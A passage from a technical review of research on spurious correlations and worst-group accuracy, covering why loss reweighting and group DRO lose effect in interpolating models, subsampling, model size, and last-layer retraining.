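| 10 | (0.65, −0.65, 0.00) | (0.58, −0.24, 0.34) |
| 100 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (0.97, −0.95, 0.02) |
| 500 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) |

The weights matter a lot at first. After ten updates with unequal weights, the model predicts 0.92 for the first example, but its prediction for the second, 0.11, has the wrong sign. The first example's error soon nearly disappears, so its heavy weight has little effect on the updates. The second example's larger error then drives the updates until the model fits that example too.

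If the second example has a weight of exactly zero, the model never has to fit it, and gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5). Any positive weight, however small, eventually leads to (1, −1, 0). Discarding examples can therefore change a model that reweighting leaves unchanged.

The solution that gradient descent reaches also depends on where it starts. If it starts at (0, 0, 1) instead of zero, it ends at (2/3, −4/3, 1/3), which also fits both examples perfectly. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining, which gives a better starting point, is a more promising remedy than reweighting the examples.

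### Classification and the max-margin solution

The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = yθ·x and the label y is 1 or −1, so z is positive when the prediction is right. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some θ classifies every training example correctly, then each doubling of that θ lowers the loss further, so the parameters never converge. Their direction does converge, though, and the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

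Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that it converges to the max-margin solution, the direction that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MM}} = \arg\max_{\|\theta\| = 1} \; \min_i \; y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i$$

The theorem covers any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. It holds because the loss on a well-classified example is close to e^(−z). As θ grows, the examples with the smallest z contribute most of the gradient, so further updates mostly push the boundary away from them.

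The formula for the max-margin solution contains no example weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why reweighting loses its effect. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, gave a simple explanation for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest point.

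An example with two training points shows how the effect fades. Let the inputs be (1, 0) for a minority and (0, 1) for a majority, both with label 1, so that the model's outputs for them are simply θ₁ and θ₂. Give the minority a weight of 8 and the majority a weight of 1. With the loss e^(−z) and very small steps, the outputs after training time t are:

$$\theta_1 = \log(1 + 8t), \qquad \theta_2 = \log(1 + t)$$

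The minority's output stays larger than the majority's, by at most log 8 (about 2.1), while both grow without limit. The minority's output is 1.45 times the majority's at t = 100 and 1.15 times at t = 1,000,000. The ratio tends to 1, its value in the max-margin direction.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of updates, so halving the distance requires roughly squaring t. The training loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t. A network can therefore have a negligible loss while the weights on its training examples still affect its predictions.

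### How weights fade in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens outside linear models. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, and nine random starting points for each. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

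The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated by comparison, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some of the random variation.

The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to stabilise. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so many practical training runs may end before the weights stop mattering.

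Some common training components preserved part of the loss weights' effect. With a penalty on large parameters, the weights still influenced the final predictions, probably because the penalty stops the parameters from growing towards the max-margin solution. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit parameter size and did not preserve the effect. The weights still affected a residual network after 1,000 passes through the training data when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but not when batch normalisation was removed. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

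The ResNet50 networks in the 2019 experiments had batch normalisation and a weak penalty. Perhaps this is why group DRO kept an advantage on Waterbirds, although it had none on CelebA with the same architecture.

Byrd and Lipton also confirmed that reweighting data differs from discarding it. When they removed images from one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. However, they weighted whole classes, so their experiments do not directly test reweighting groups within a class, such as waterbirds on land.

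### Extending the proof to group DRO

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so a theorem about fixed weights does not cover it. Zhai and colleagues define "generalized reweighting", which includes group DRO, as any method that repeatedly lowers a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change. For linear regression, the span argument still works because each update is a combination of the inputs whatever the weights are. It requires only that the training error reaches zero, and they prove that it does if the weights settle at positive values.

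An experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates this. A linear model with 784 parameters ended with the same parameters whether it was trained with ERM, fixed weights or group DRO.

For neural networks, the proof requires every layer to be extremely wide. Each parameter then moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output at the start. The span argument applies to this linear model, so for any test input of bounded size, the difference between the network's predictions under generalized reweighting and under ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows.

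This result holds for fully connected networks with the squared loss, a small step size and unlimited training time. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds, so the unregularised result for classification covers only linear models. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks may not be representative of ordinary ones. Their theorem makes it plausible that the fading in Byrd and Lipton's experiments has the same cause as in linear models, but it doesn't prove that group DRO must fail in a ResNet50 or in BERT.

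### Penalties and early stopping

Researchers who want to keep changing the objective have several replies, each of which breaks a different step of the proof. Regularisation prevents the training error from reaching zero. With a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖², the linear regression example has these solutions:

| Penalty μ | Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | Unequal weights (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.83, −0.83, 0.00) | (0.75, −0.58, 0.17) |
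| 0.001 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, −0.99, 0.00) |

With the larger penalty, the model can't fit both examples exactly, and the weights determine how the error is divided between them. Under unequal weights, it predicts 0.92 for the first example and only −0.42 for the second. With the smaller penalty, the model fits both examples almost perfectly, and the weights hardly affect its predictions.

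Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with the squared loss. If the regularised network's final training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before reweighting can help, which is consistent with group DRO needing strong penalties on CelebA.

Early stopping does not change the limit that training approaches, but it ends training before the model gets there, as in the row for ten updates in the earlier table. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses the effect of re-weighting early in training for overparameterised models with the squared loss. It leaves other losses and performance on test data to future work.

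Byrd and Lipton object that, with these remedies, how much the weights count depends on the penalty or the stopping time. An engineer who has calculated that the minority should count eight times as much has no principled way to choose a penalty that produces this effect. Zhai and colleagues add that on benchmarks with more realistic shifts, reweighting and DRO methods did not significantly outperform ERM even with early stopping.

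### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. When the loss has an exponential tail, multiplying it by 8 only shifts it, because 8e^(−z) is about e^(−(z − 2.1)). This fixed shift becomes negligible as z grows. Nacson, Lee and colleagues had already shown in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that gradient descent leads to the max-margin solution for many losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

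Wang and colleagues therefore use a loss that falls like 1/z^α once z is large. They prove that for linear models on separable data, gradient descent then converges to a direction that depends on the weights:

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\| = 1} \; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{with every } y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i > 0$$

In the example with two training points and α = 1, the minority's loss has weight 8, and the ratio of the minority's output to the majority's approaches the cube root of that weight, which is 2. Multiplying 1/z by 8 is the same as dividing z by 8, which changes z by the same proportion however large z is.

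They also analyse an imbalanced problem in which each class forms a cluster and the test data are balanced. When the imbalance is severe, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least one eighth of test cases. The polynomial loss can bring the error close to zero, but the minority's weight has to be about the cube of the imbalance. If one class is ten times as common as the other, examples from the rarer class need a weight of about 1,000 instead of the textbook 10.

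For an experiment on real images, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on 2% of CelebA, with only 33 images in the smallest group. All the networks trained until they fitted every example. The test set was balanced across the four groups:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 79.6 | 43.1 |
| Cross-entropy with weights | 79.3 | 43.1 |
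| Polynomial loss with weights | 82.4 | 53.3 |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| Polynomial loss with group DRO | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| Cross-entropy on equal-sized groups | 82.3 | 72.1 |

Ordinary weights made almost no difference under cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. The two worst-group figures are the same, including their standard errors. That could be a copying mistake, but the averages are also close. Weights did help with the polynomial loss.

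Two other rows are hard to explain simply. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 17 points with the usual loss, even though these networks fit all their training data. The highest worst-group accuracy came from discarding images until every group had 33, which left 132 of 3,255. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but it suggests a new loss may not be the most effective way to use so few minority examples.

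### Different margins for different groups

Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail but scale the model's output differently for each group. Their loss for an example in group g has three adjustable constants:

$$\ell = \omega_g \,\log\!\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g z}\right)$$

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι shifts the output and Δ multiplies it. For linear models on separable data, Kini and colleagues prove that ω and ι have no effect on the limit, but Δ changes the margins. A group with a smaller Δ needs a larger output to reach the same loss, so the boundary ends up farther from its examples. In the example with two training points, if the minority has Δ = ½ and the majority has Δ = 1, the minority's output approaches twice the majority's, even without weighting the groups.

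At the start of training, when the outputs are near zero, the same constant makes the minority's output grow more slowly, because a factor of ½ then acts like a weight of ½. In the example, the minority's output catches up at t = 8. Kini and colleagues use ι to offset this early disadvantage, so an adjustment that doesn't change the limit can still make training faster.

On Waterbirds, a ResNet50 trained for 300 passes with the new loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 68.1% for cross-entropy and 75.2% for group DRO. Combining group DRO with the Δ factors alone gave 79.9%. These are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of about two points. The new loss's small lead over group DRO could therefore be due to chance, but both clearly beat cross-entropy.

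Group DRO did better than ERM in some networks trained well past the point of fitting their data. The theorems describe a limit, but real training may stop far from it or use components that the theorems leave out. When a model can fit all its training data, it is therefore more accurate to call changing the loss weights unreliable than useless.

### What decides between perfect fits

Losses with polynomial tails or group-specific margins also approach zero as a classifier that fits all the training data is scaled up, so their minimum values do not favour a robust solution over a fragile one. These losses do change the direction in which gradient descent moves, and their shape can matter only through this effect.

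A training procedure's preference for one perfect fit over another is its inductive bias, which depends on both the model and the optimiser. In the linear regression example, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest norm, but the norm depends on how the model represents its inputs. If the model doubles the first feature before using it, gradient descent ends with weights of (4/3, −2/3, −1/3) on the original features instead of (1, −1, 0). Both rules fit the two training examples perfectly, but only the new one uses the third feature, so they give different predictions for a new input such as (0, 0, 1).

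The optimiser matters just as much. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time, leads to a solution that maximises a different kind of margin. They also note that Adam, a widely used optimiser with adaptive step sizes, changes the bias. The claim that gradient descent "prefers simple solutions" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies the features used to measure simplicity.

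## Whether larger models help or harm minority groups

The simplest way to test whether the model is at fault is to make it larger and keep everything else fixed. Average accuracy usually improves with size, even after a model has enough parameters to interpolate its training data. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured whether accuracy on the worst group improves too.

They trained models of many sizes with a reweighted loss that gave every group the same total weight. For CelebA, they used a residual network with ten layers and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a frozen, pretrained ResNet18 and converted the output into random features, which are fixed random combinations of the output with negative values set to zero. They then fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 of these features. The table gives the worst-group error on new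 images, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy:

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% (width 1) | 26.6% (90 features) |
| Reweighted, interpolating models | rising above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| ERM, every size | above 50% | about 44% |

The best models were too small to fit all their training data and had worst-group training errors of 12.4% and 17.7%. Larger models had lower average errors but did much worse on blond men and on waterbirds on land.

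The last row shows that small models also did badly without reweighting. Making a model larger therefore removed the benefit of reweighting, rather than spoiling an ERM solution that had been good. This is what one would expect if weights lose their effect once a model fits all the training data.

### The memorisation argument

The interpolating networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the network fits a training point through details that don't help it classify other points. But a large network could also have learned the same rule as the small network and memorised only the training points that this rule misclassifies. They built a synthetic dataset to find out why large networks don't do this.

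The dataset has 3,000 points, each with a label and a spurious attribute, both of which are either 1 or −1. The two match for the 2,700 majority points and differ for the 300 minority points. Each input consists of 100 core numbers, each equal to the label plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to the attribute plus noise with a variance of 1. Averaging 100 numbers divides the noise variance by 100, so the average of the core numbers has a noise variance of 1, and its sign differs from the label's for about 16% of points. The average of the spurious numbers almost always has the same sign as the attribute.

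A rough count of mistakes then reproduces all three rows of the table:

1. A small model trained by ERM can't memorise, so it needs a rule with few errors. The spurious feature is wrong for 10% of points and the core feature for 16%, so the spurious feature wins.
2. Reweighting makes the minority count for half of the total. The spurious feature is now wrong for 50% of the weighted data and the core feature still for 16%, so a small model uses the core feature.
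3. A large model can memorise whatever its rule gets wrong. With the spurious feature, it has to memorise the 300 minority points. With the core feature, it has to memorise about 476 points from all the groups. If training favours solutions with less memorisation, it ends with the spurious feature, whatever the weights are.

With reweighting, the best small model in this simulation had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

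The harm from increasing model size depends on the majority's share of the data and on the spurious-core information ratio, which is the variance of the core noise divided by that of the spurious noise (100 in this dataset). The majority's share matters because a smaller minority leaves fewer points to memorise. In the rough count, relying on the core feature requires less memorisation once the minority exceeds 16%. In the simulations, increasing model size did harm only when both quantities were high enough. A higher ratio hardly affected small models, whereas a larger majority raised the worst-group error at every size.

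### What memorising costs in a linear model

The third step assumes that training avoids memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues justify this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared norm of about σ². Adding c/σ² times one example's noise vector to the weights raises the output for that example by c and hardly changes the outputs for other examples. It also adds c²/σ² to the squared norm of the weights.

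Each memorised point therefore has a price. Gradient descent tends to the max-margin solution, which has the same direction as the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Let w_spu be a suitable set of weights that ignores the core feature, and w_core any set that fits the data and ignores the spurious feature. The researchers prove that, for some constants γ:

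$$\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

The first bound grows with the number of minority examples, n_min, and the second with the total number of examples, n. If the minority is small enough, using the spurious feature gives the smaller norm.

They use this to prove that, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. With the same degree of imbalance, a reweighted classifier without noise features can keep that error below one quarter. However, the theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them, so the dataset must have more than 200,000 examples. The minority's share of Waterbirds is about a hundred times larger than the theorem allows, so the theorem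 proves that model size can cause this failure, but not that it did so on Waterbirds.

The theory also assumes that the core feature is noisy. But a bird's shape may be a very reliable guide to its label, only harder to compute than the background colour. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network might then rely on the background because it is simpler, not because it requires less memorisation.

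### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

The memorisation argument suggests discarding most of the majority points, although this looks wasteful. If one discards 2,400 of the 2,700 majority points in the synthetic dataset, a model that uses the spurious feature still has to memorise 300 points, but a model that uses the core feature now has to memorise only 16% of 600, or about 95. Reweighting keeps every point, so it doesn't change either number.

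On CelebA, subsampling to equal groups keeps 5,548 of the 162,770 training photographs. An interpolating network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the photographs with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. After subsampling, making the model larger lowered both worst-group and average error. But the best ERM network had a much lower average error, 4.6%.

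Strong regularisation also helped large reweighted models. On CelebA, though, a small model was still the best of the reweighted ones.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers a geometric explanation that doesn't mention memorisation. With a single feature, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the two closest points of opposite classes, so its position depends only on the most extreme points. These usually lie further out in a larger sample. If both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme point lies about 3.9 from the centre of a class of 10,000 points, and about 2.5 from the centre of a class of 100. This moves the boundary about 0.7 towards the smaller class. Keeping only 100 points of each class brings the boundary back to the middle, on average.

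Subsampling does not help when each class is spread evenly over an interval, because even a modest sample nearly reaches its ends. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes, where the imbalance tilts the decision boundary. So whether subsampling helps depends on the tails of the data as well as the group sizes.

### Simple balancing as a rival to group DRO

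If discarding data works so well, more elaborate methods may be unnecessary. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on the three usual datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic". The attribute in CivilComments is whether the comment mentions an identity, such as a religion. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how many points the mean over the four datasets fell when the researchers allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping.

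| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | −9.4 |
| Equal group sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | −12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | −10.3 |

The last column agrees well with the theory. Equal group sampling and group DRO both depend on regularisation, while subsampling hardly does. Subsampling was also faster, taking about 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39.

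Reweighting and subsampling differ less than they seem to when training stops early because, as Idrissi and colleagues point out, the reweighted network has in effect trained on a subsample of the majority. For example, one pass of equal group sampling on CelebA draws about 40,700 photographs from each group. Each blond man appears about 29 times, but only about 43% of the women without blond hair appear at all.

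MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO more than eight points ahead of every other method. Only 7% of its training examples contain a negation word, so the spurious feature has limited use and the network has to learn other features. Subsampling to six equal groups would keep 9,126 of 206,175 examples. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing this much data cancels out the gain from removing a mild correlation.

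ERM did far better here than in the 2019 experiments, where its worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed below 50%. A likely reason is more extensive tuning, which relied on group labels in the validation data. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered the mean by 15.6 points for ERM and 10.4 for group subsampling. An engineer without group labels should not expect to reach the accuracies in the table.

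### Balancing classes without group labels

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an engineer knows the classes but not the groups. They balanced the classes by discarding examples of the larger class, drawing examples of the smaller class more often, or weighting the smaller class more heavily in the loss. Unlike Idrissi and colleagues, they trained every network to completion.

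On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both methods that keep all the data, and it ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class because training repeated the same few examples so often or weighted them so heavily.

Discarding data to balance the classes raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds. The effect depended on which classes contained the small groups. On CelebA, the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so balancing keeps all of them and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to about 2.9%. Waterbirds also has a small group in the larger class, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group.

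A compromise method discards some of the larger class and then samples the two classes equally often. It gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, with twice as many landbirds as waterbirds left) and on CivilComments (77.6%, with a ratio of three to one). On CelebA, discarding until the classes were equal still worked best, at 74.1%. Worst-*class* accuracy on validation data, which can be measured without group labels, selected the same method as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

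Idrissi and colleagues had advised against balancing classes by discarding data. On CelebA, discarding data gave them 79.9%, compared with 82.9% for sampling the classes equally often. The two papers don't really contradict each other on this dataset, because equal sampling did better when the researchers used group labels to decide when to stop training but collapsed when training ran to the end.

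### Size without reweighting

The 2020 experiments mainly concern reweighted models, but most engineers train by ERM. So Pham, Chan and colleagues varied model size under ERM in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), using three families of image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and BERT. They changed depth and width separately, and trained the networks until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data.

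Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18. Size made no clear difference on CelebA, or on any dataset when the networks started from random parameters. Larger models did not clearly harm the worst group in any series.

*the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a set of informal research notes, reports a similar pattern for pretrained ResNets. Over 11 runs, it found a slight benefit from scale on Waterbirds and no consistent trend on CelebA. Its author suspected that the training settings were poorly tuned for CelebA. Pham and colleagues have a related problem because they used the same settings for every model size within a series. A flat trend might hide a benefit that appears only when each size is tuned separately.

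Saying that larger models do not harm minority groups is also a weak claim when accuracy on those groups is already poor. Pham and colleagues' comparison with group DRO appears to list ERM accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA. These are probably mislabeled error rates, since they would correspond to accuracies of 60.5% and 41.6%, close to those of the 2019 networks. Either way, group DRO did far better, and Pham and colleagues recommend it when group labels are available.

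LaBonte and colleagues then studied model size and class balancing together, using pretrained networks of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that interpolated and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as networks grew, with the largest declines on CivilComments.

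### Which disagreements are real

Set side by side, most of these results turn out to answer different questions:

| Study | Training | Models | Effect of larger size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Groups reweighted | Small ResNets, random features | Harmful |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Groups subsampled | Small ResNets, random features | Helpful |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | Small ResNets, random features | Poor results at every size |
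| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Networks trained from scratch | None |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Pretrained networks | Helpful or none |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Pretrained networks | Generally helpful |
| LaBonte and colleagues | No balancing or the wrong kind | Pretrained networks | None or harmful |

The best-known conflict is between the 2020 paper and Pham and colleagues, but their results are mostly compatible. The 2020 paper found that larger models did harm under reweighted training, whereas Pham and colleagues studied ERM. When they repeated the 2020 setups under ERM, they also found worst-group errors near 50% in large models, though error fell slightly as size increased. The confusion persists partly because later papers misreport the training objective. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, attribute the 2020 harm to ERM on imbalanced classes.

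For pretrained networks trained with ERM and no balancing, Pham and colleagues found that larger models did not harm minority groups, while LaBonte and colleagues found that they sometimes did. Even this disagreement may come from the data, because the clearest declines were on CivilComments, which Pham and colleagues did not test. Both papers found that larger networks do better on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced.

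The effect of size also depends on the architecture. When LaBonte and colleagues added class balancing to ResNets, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose at every size, but larger ResNets did no better than smaller ones. With ConvNeXt-V2, a newer family of image networks, larger models did do better. A claim that size helps on CelebA therefore needs to specify the architecture as well as the objective.

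### Theories of size under ERM

The theoretical results also disagree, and again depend on their assumptions. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyses regression on random features with two groups. The groups have the same input distribution but different coefficients relating inputs to the target. Once the model is large enough to interpolate, adding features lowers the minority's error or leaves it unchanged.

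This result compares interpolating models only with each other, so a smaller model might still do better than all of them. Maity and colleagues first analysed ordinary linear regression, where overparameterisation made predictions for the minority worse when the noise was low. They moved to random features because the linear result did not match the experiments of Pham and colleagues. The random-features result's agreement with those experiments is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would have been.

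They also report that in classification, unlike in regression, larger models helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficients was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. When the angle is obtuse, a rule that suits the majority tends to be wrong for the minority, which resembles what happens with a misleading background.

The setup differs from Waterbirds, however. If the two groups have opposite coefficients, the same input requires opposite answers, so no model can be right for both unless its input identifies the group. In Waterbirds, the bird is visible even when a waterbird is photographed on land, so one rule can be right for every group.

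If the majority makes up 80% of the data, subsampling to balance the groups discards 60% of all examples. In the same theory, subsampling lowered the minority's error most when the groups' coefficients were very different. When the coefficients were similar, it was slightly worse than ERM in very large models, because the discarded majority examples would have been useful for the minority too.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures reliance on the spurious feature directly. For a picture of a boat on a blue background, this would mean replacing only the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the model's output still correlates with the original label. For linear regression with more examples than parameters and no penalty on large parameters, this correlation is zero on average. Adding such a penalty makes it positive.

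The paper then proves that a random-feature model with far more parameters than examples makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty on its parameters, even if nobody has added one. The strength of this effective penalty is:

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{D}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{D}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda$$

Here D is the number of input dimensions, n the number of examples, p the number of parameters and λ the explicit penalty. The activation function, which makes the model non-linear, has a linear part of strength μ₁ and a non-linear part of strength μ̃.

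When λ is zero, only the first term remains, and it doesn't contain p. A very large model can therefore rely on the spurious feature without any explicit penalty, but making it larger changes nothing. The activation function does matter. In an experiment with 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, the common choice, tanh, gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

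This would explain why size had so little effect in the networks that Pham and colleagues trained from scratch, although the theorem covers only the squared loss and features that stay fixed during training. The theorem can't explain the gains in pretrained networks. A larger pretrained network has more parameters and also starts with different learned features, so we can't tell from experiments that change both at once which one helped the minority.

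## Architecture, pretraining and what the last layer does with features

To study a network's features separately from its size, researchers freeze them and replace only the last layer, which is a linear classifier. This layer computes a score for each label as Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants, and picks the label with the highest score. If some choice of W and b lets it classify waterbirds on land reliably, the features already contained a usable description of the bird.

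The strongest version of the modelling view is that a network with good enough features would not fail on minority groups even when trained with ERM. Experiments with frozen features also test this claim.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a procedure that they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

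1. Train the whole network by ERM on the usual imbalanced data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and compute the features of a small set of examples in which all groups are equally large.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these features by logistic regression.

They make the balanced set by subsampling the validation data, which for Waterbirds leaves 133 images per group, or 532 in total. A ResNet50 produces 2,048 features, far more than there are images, so they add a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They also fit the classifier ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

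The table gives worst-group and average test accuracy in per cent. The group DRO figures come from earlier papers, and the CivilComments figures are for the worst of 16 overlapping groups.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with refitted last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
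| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

A new last layer roughly matches group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. Like group DRO, it raises average error, from 1.9% to 5.8% on Waterbirds.

### Whether ERM had learned the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues infer that ERM had learned the core feature and that the last layer gave it too little weight. Suppose a network reduces each image to two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each 1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer computes 1.0 × bird + 1.5 × background, and a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on land scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is wrong. On a plain grey background, where the background feature is zero, the same bird scores 1.0, which is right. Lowering the background's weight to 0.2 corrects the score on land to 0.8 without changing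 either feature.

Real networks behave roughly like this on Waterbirds, where their score for a picture is close to the sum of their separate scores for the bird and the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ordinary ERM network on birds with grey backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Another network, trained without minority examples, scored 38.4% on the usual test images and 94.0% on the grey-background ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds.

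However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may not have learned about birds from Waterbirds. To check this, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted only a last layer on a pretrained ResNet50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network had trained on Waterbirds first. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network with more pretraining data, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of feature learning. The high accuracy after refitting shows that the features were sufficient on this benchmark, but it is little evidence of what ERM learns from data with a spurious correlation.

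Better evidence comes from networks that started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ones on Dominoes, a family of datasets in which each image stacks two pictures. The upper picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature, and the lower one is the core feature. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Even so, a logistic regression on the frozen features could recover the core feature well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the regression recovered the core feature in all three datasets almost as accurately as a network trained without the spurious digit.

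### What the training method changes

If refitting the last layer does about as well as group DRO, group DRO may also work mainly through the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by refitting the last layers of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After refitting, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no training method that reweights groups or classes, or minimises the worst group's loss, beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer.

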